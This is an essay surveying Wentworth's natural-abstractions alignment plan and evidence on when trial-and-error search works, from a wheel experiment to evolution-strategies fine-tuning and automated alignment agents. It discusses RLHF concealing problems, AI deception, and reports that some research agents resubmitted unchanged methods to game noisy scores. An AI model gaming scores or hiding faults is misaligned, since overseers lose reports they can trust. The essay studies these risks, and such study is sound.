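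Whether real minds share concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what words are likely to refer to. They also cite work suggesting that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained models with random settings scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared architecture rather than from what they learned about the world. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models process their inputs and didn't extend to how they reason. These findings don't contradict the theorem, but they weaken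 one of the main reasons to expect that it applies.

### Understanding first, alignment afterwards

Wentworth published a plan for alignment in 2021 and has updated it around the end of most years since. In the original version, *the plan*, he argued that improving today's systems step by step wouldn't solve alignment, just as nobody could reach the moon by making gliders fly further. He still valued engineering as a way to learn, since failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

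*The Plan* (2023) proposes that researchers first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction, until they can reliably interpret what happens inside an AI. They would then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good goal and point its general-purpose search at that goal, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

Theory comes first because researchers have to know what to look for inside a network. Many have treated single neurons as the units that represent concepts, only to find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they chose the units instead of discovering them. He makes the same point about dividing up work. If one team piles up rocks, another tests widgets, and they consult each other only about office space, the widget team could get rid of all the rocks or install a machine that shakes the whole building without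 breaking any rule. The problem determines which divisions work, and somebody has to study it to find them. This partly answers the reader who asked where useful divisions come from, but leaves open how long it takes to find them.

He also wants definitions that hold up when someone tries hard to get around them. For example, if an engineer only makes sure that the radio signal leaking from a secure device has zero correlation with the data inside, an adversary could still recover the data from more complicated statistical patterns. If the signal and the data have zero mutual information, no analysis of the signal will reveal anything about the data. Wentworth hopes to find equally robust definitions for the concepts that alignment needs.

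The last step has drawn strong objections. One reader of the 2025 update argued that a mind's values are spread messily throughout it, so there is no single place to write in a new goal. Another replied that people can plan quite well for goals they don't have, which suggests that the planning machinery is easy to redirect. The first reader accepted this for a task like ten minutes of work on a maths problem, but thought that someone who worked on it for years would start to wonder why, and that removing the ability to ask such questions would ruin the person's thinking.

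### When nobody can see what went wrong

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes a separate case against relying on trial and error, one that doesn't depend on the number of variables. Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works for alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. One of the most basic failures is that nobody notices the problem.

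Suppose a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can fix the errors or make the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same flaw. It removes some of the problems that raters notice and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

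People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have taken decades to reveal the harm.

Sometimes the goal itself is hard to measure. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out that trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice but can't show whether he should vote for her.

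A faster computer helps somewhat when a search is slow, but it makes these problems worse because a stronger search finds more solutions that only look good.

One reader objected that the essay sets up a false dichotomy between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. If difficulty varies along a range, the reader argued, RLHF could fix enough problems to decide the outcome in the middle cases. Wentworth replied that companies will train away any problem their customers can see, whether or not alignment researchers work on RLHF, so extra research on it would matter only in a narrow band of cases. He conceded that this was a substantive claim about how likely those cases are, and that he put the chance of iteration failing close to 1. The essay doesn't establish either claim. Its examples show how iteration can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

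The novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms took up this point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). Harms imagines a very cautious team that starts with a roughly human-level AI trained to accept correction, and tries to improve it step by step. He guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what the team really wants a 70% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud. He and Wentworth both consider failure likely, but they disagree about whether it is certain.

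Wentworth answered that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, but can't reward it for actually doing so. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a teacher can't see understanding either, but each harder test a student passes is some evidence of it. Wentworth thought this kind of reasoning mostly fails in practice, because people misunderstand how what they measure relates to what they care about. It is then "a coinflip" whether they even change their minds in the right direction, and they would do better to ignore the measurement.

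That is good advice for someone who has no idea how the two are related. It is too strong as a general rule, because scientists have learned about many hidden things, such as atoms, from indirect measurements they gradually came to understand. A commenter in the same discussion also pointed out that researchers can already run crude checks for deception on an AI's internals, which is closer to what Wentworth usually recommends.

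### How the plan has gone

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan better than even odds of working before AI killed everyone. Privately he expected it to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five to put them into practice. A year later the theory was ahead of schedule and the practice slightly behind. He had hoped to have efficient ways to compute natural abstractions in simulated worlds by then, but that "basically didn't happen". Attempts failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, though a more limited calculation worked well on a small image-generating network. He warned that when theory runs ahead of practice, it can be a sign that the theory has lost touch with reality, but the gap was still too small to worry him much.

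*The Plan* (2024) reports a more serious test. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. They took the easiest approach at each step, half expecting it to fail but hoping to learn something if it did. The editor didn't work well, they learned very little, and they now consider the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

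This suggests that the theorems don't yet provide a way to find natural latents in a real network, though it doesn't refute them. The lack of useful feedback is more worrying, because Wentworth had wanted a product so that users would show him where the theory was wrong.

By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the wider field would settle on a shared approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. The *Natural Abstractions* entry in a survey of AI safety research puts the number of full-time researchers in that area at between one and ten.

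Wentworth also guessed that the excitement about AI models trained to reason at length was overblown, which would leave about ten years for alignment research and probably bring a slump in AI soon. If he was wrong, there might be only two or three years, and AI would have to do much of the research. Models have improved very quickly since then, so the second possibility now looks closer to the truth.

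In the 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and says the main focus has moved to finding the next one. He describes this work as wide open and doesn't know what the next foothold will look like. One line of work studies physical systems to find which summaries suit them, and the other studies trained networks to see how they store such summaries. He lists several things natural latents leave unexplained. For instance, they may show which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about the law itself. The physicist who commented on the sled essay had raised the same difficulty almost five years earlier.

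### Can theorists find their mistakes without experiments?

Wentworth's work belongs to agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents, goals and world models are. In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair, another researcher in the field, says experiments seem irrelevant to this work at this stage. The powerful agents it concerns didn't exist when Altair wrote, and Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, which mathematicians largely developed before anyone built a general-purpose computer.

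An anonymous commenter attacked this view at length, arguing that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a million similar ones don't, and only observation can tell them apart. According to the commenter, people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and theories can be tested on both humans and current AI models. The commenter used Wentworth as an example, citing the failed image editor and his statement that he had resolved his main confusions about human values. Other readers considered the model behind that statement incompatible with the evidence.

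A reader called aysja replied that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking that preceded experiments, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The commenter answered that those physical theories succeeded because scientists later tested them and threw out the ones that failed.

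Altair then narrowed the claim, explaining that "experiments" hadn't meant all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether the assumptions are realistic, but after more than three years there was still no theory ready to test. The remaining, smaller disagreement is about how long a field can reasonably go without such a theory.

Wentworth's own argument in *MATS Models* supports the critics here. If there are exponentially many theories, proofs can eliminate the inconsistent ones, but a vast number will remain, and only observations can narrow those down. He answers that observations don't have to come from new experiments. In one of his training exercises, people consider what they would already expect to see in everyday life if a theory were true. He also checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as gases.

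This helps, but familiar examples are a weak test, because a theorist can adjust the theory until it fits them. A reader of the 2025 update compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few particulars to the most general principles. In this reader's view, natural latents lump together very different things, such as a particular solid object and the whole category of trees. The same reader ranks Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment, so the complaint doesn't come from a dislike of theory. A prediction about something nobody has looked at yet would answer this criticism better than another familiar example.

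The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for a similar kind of theory for neural network training, where researchers can test it. Its *Learning Theory* agenda notes that training involves billions of parameters, but that a useful description "might require only a few macroscopic variables". AISI asks what those variables are and whether equations for them could predict how training will turn out. It warns that without such a theory, developers are building advanced AI by trial and error.

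One of AISI's questions closely resembles Wentworth's second yeast experiment. Networks with identical architectures can either memorize their training data or learn general rules, and AISI wants to know which variables determine the outcome. Researchers can repeat small training runs as often as they like and record everything that happens inside the network, so they could find out fairly quickly if a proposed variable was the wrong one.

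## When does trial and error work despite many variables?

Wentworth's advice to look inside a system would matter less if people could regularly improve complicated things without understanding them. He cites an experiment, published in 2019 by Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi, in which people seemed to do that. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that participants had to get a wheel down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible.

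### A wheel with four weights

The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that participants could fix at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 settings. Participants were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person made five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting.

Participants' last wheels averaged about 124 metres per hour for the first person in each chain and about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154. Each participant also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.6 out of ten at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end. Random guessing would score 3.3 on average, because "no difference" was a third possible answer.

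In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to the speeds. The wheel's speed depends on two factors, how close the weights are to the axle and where the centre of mass lies. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that mentioned both. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have revealed the other's effect. An incomplete gears-level model can therefore lead people to search too narrowly and miss a factor that matters.

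The wheel has only four dimensions, and its effective dimension is about two. The researchers thought this made their test conservative, since people who can't understand a simple wheel are unlikely to have understood a bow. That argument about understanding is reasonable, but having few variables also makes blind search easier. Someone who tried 25 random settings, as many as a whole chain tried, could expect the best one to be among the fastest 4% of all settings.

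The participants also used some judgment. Morin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, pointed out that they avoided settings that reduced both acceleration and speed. The experimenters agree that intelligence plays some part. Nobody has run the experiment with a thousand spokes, but researchers have done something similar with language models.

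### Thirty random changes to billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models further on particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning, without calculating gradients. Their method makes 30 copies of the model, adds a little random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below, and repeats the process. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies per step for models with only a few million parameters.

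The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with the best result from two standard gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO, after the same number of training evaluations.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best gradient-based result | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
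| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

This is consistent with the theorems about black-box search, because those theorems assume an exact gradient, which PPO and GRPO don't have. An answer is either right or wrong, so there is no smooth score to differentiate. Both methods sample many answers and use backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely, which gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of trial and error, one that varies the answers and one that varies the parameters.

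Even so, 30 copies seem far too few for 7 billion parameters.

### Why so few copies are enough

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the effective dimension near a trained model is low, meaning that a few directions change the score sharply and the rest barely change it. If the number of important directions grew with the size of the model, larger models should need more randomly perturbed copies to find a good improvement. Liang and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the best improvement among the first N copies. The gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, whatever the model's size. They didn't measure the curvature in all directions, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

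Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, nearly all the perturbed copies scored worse than the original model in every round, yet the original kept improving. In so many dimensions, random perturbations all have almost exactly the same length, so the copies all lose about the same amount by moving away from a good position. The remaining differences in score still show which directions are better. Combining all 30 copies worked better than following only the best one.

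Their mathematical model also shows what a low effective dimension contributes. Let g be the steepness of the slope, α the step size, N the number of copies and T the curvature added up over all directions. If the perturbations are small and the scores contain no noise, one step improves the score on average by about

αg − α²T/(2N).

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient, and the second is the loss from moving sideways. With the best choice of α, the improvement is Ng²/(2T). The best step along the exact gradient gains g²/(2c), where c is the curvature in that direction. As long as N is well below T/c, the N copies therefore make about

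Nc/T

of the progress of one exact gradient step. If all n directions curve equally, T is nc and each copy is worth 1/n of a gradient step, which is the rate per test for E. coli search. But if only r directions curve and the rest are flat, T is rc and each copy is worth 1/r. The flat directions drop out of the calculation.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates that r is about 10⁻⁷ of the number of parameters, assuming that curvature falls off steeply from one direction to the next. For a model with 7 billion parameters, r would be about 700 directions, and thirty copies would make about 4% of the progress of an exact gradient step, compared with four billionths if every direction mattered equally.

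The search is still very poorly aimed. Dailey and colleagues calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit it moves in the useful direction. The 1/√n rate per unit of distance still holds, but moving a long way does very little harm when most directions barely affect the score.

More direct evidence comes from training very few numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on a set of school maths problems by training just 13 numbers, each of which adjusts the whole network in a fixed pattern. For four such numbers or fewer, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced gradients with a statistical model fitted to the scores so far, which they used to choose the next setting to try. This generally matched or beat gradient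 training of the same numbers, with about 30% of the computation.

### What the earlier training contributes

All these models had already been through pretraining, in which a network learns from enormous amounts of text using backpropagation. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how much pretraining matters by removing step-by-step search. They made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 best and had them vote on each answer. This method mostly matched or beat the standard ones on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, although the standard methods also improve when they get 50 votes. It scored close to zero on models without pretraining and didn't help a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters.

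On one maths test, 19 percentage points of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format and 12 from solving problems the original model had got wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any parameters. They added a random bias to the model's outputs, then selected and voted in the same way. These findings weaken Gan and Isola's evidence that good models lie all around a trained one.

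Trial and error can work without a good starting point. Dailey and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network with 60,000 parameters from a random start, using 16 copies of the network per step. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model this way takes a large number of copies per step.

These experiments refute the claim that blind search always fails when there are very many variables. They are consistent with Wentworth's other claim, that only a few directions usually matter, and he had already accepted black-box search where a computer can test designs easily. But they count against his advice in one respect, because Qiu and colleagues did not need to identify those directions. Knowing something about them may still help. *Hyper-ES* (2026) restricts the random search to a small space built from directions that already reduce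 the model's errors.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied trial and error to alignment research. They chose ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. For up to 48 hours, the agents used scores from a separate program to decide what to try next.

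The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, their methods didn't generalize.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison. The agents probably did better more because they could test their ideas than because their ideas were better.

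A literature review guided the agents' search. In a single trial without the review, they achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%. They also stayed close to what they had read, and 98% of their methods for training models not to agree with users' mistakes took the same basic approach. Nobody knows the effective dimension of the space of training methods, but the agents explored only a small, promising part of it.

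All of this depends on having benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise. AI agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

### Choosing what to work on

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether AI models can judge alignment research before anyone has done it. They gave models pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time.

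If people match the experts' labels only about three-quarters of the time, the labels are an uncertain guide to which proposal is better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of machine learning with the papers researchers in those areas later published. The AI agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, their proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and lagged furthest in expected success.

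This fits with what Chen and colleagues found. Five agents that can together try about 150 methods in two days don't need to know beforehand which will work, but someone choosing a year-long project does.

### Four conditions

The cases differ in how many resources a test takes, whether the score is reliable, how good the starting point is and how many directions matter.

| Case | Cheap tests | Trustworthy score | Good starting point | Low effective dimension |
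|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Yes | Yes, a timer | Partly, from intuition and earlier attempts | Yes, about two |
| Fine-tuning language models | Yes | Mostly, though formatting affects it | Yes, a pretrained model | Probably |
| Measurable alignment failures | Yes, 30 minutes of training | Partly, several benchmarks | Yes, published methods | Unknown |
| Choosing alignment proposals | Often not | No, experts disagree | Varies | Unknown |

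Quick tests can make up for a higher effective dimension. With 700 important directions, random search needs about 700 tests to match one exact gradient step. That takes under 12 minutes if each test takes a second, but 58 years if each takes a month. A good starting point also helps by shortening the search.

None of these makes up for a bad score. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. Random perturbation didn't lead to this in their experiments, but the score did nothing to prevent it.

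When many methods are tried, the best score can mislead even without any deception. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to exploit this. Of 1,601 methods, 39 were flagged for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. A fresh test removes that kind of luck, but it doesn't help if every test misses the same deception.
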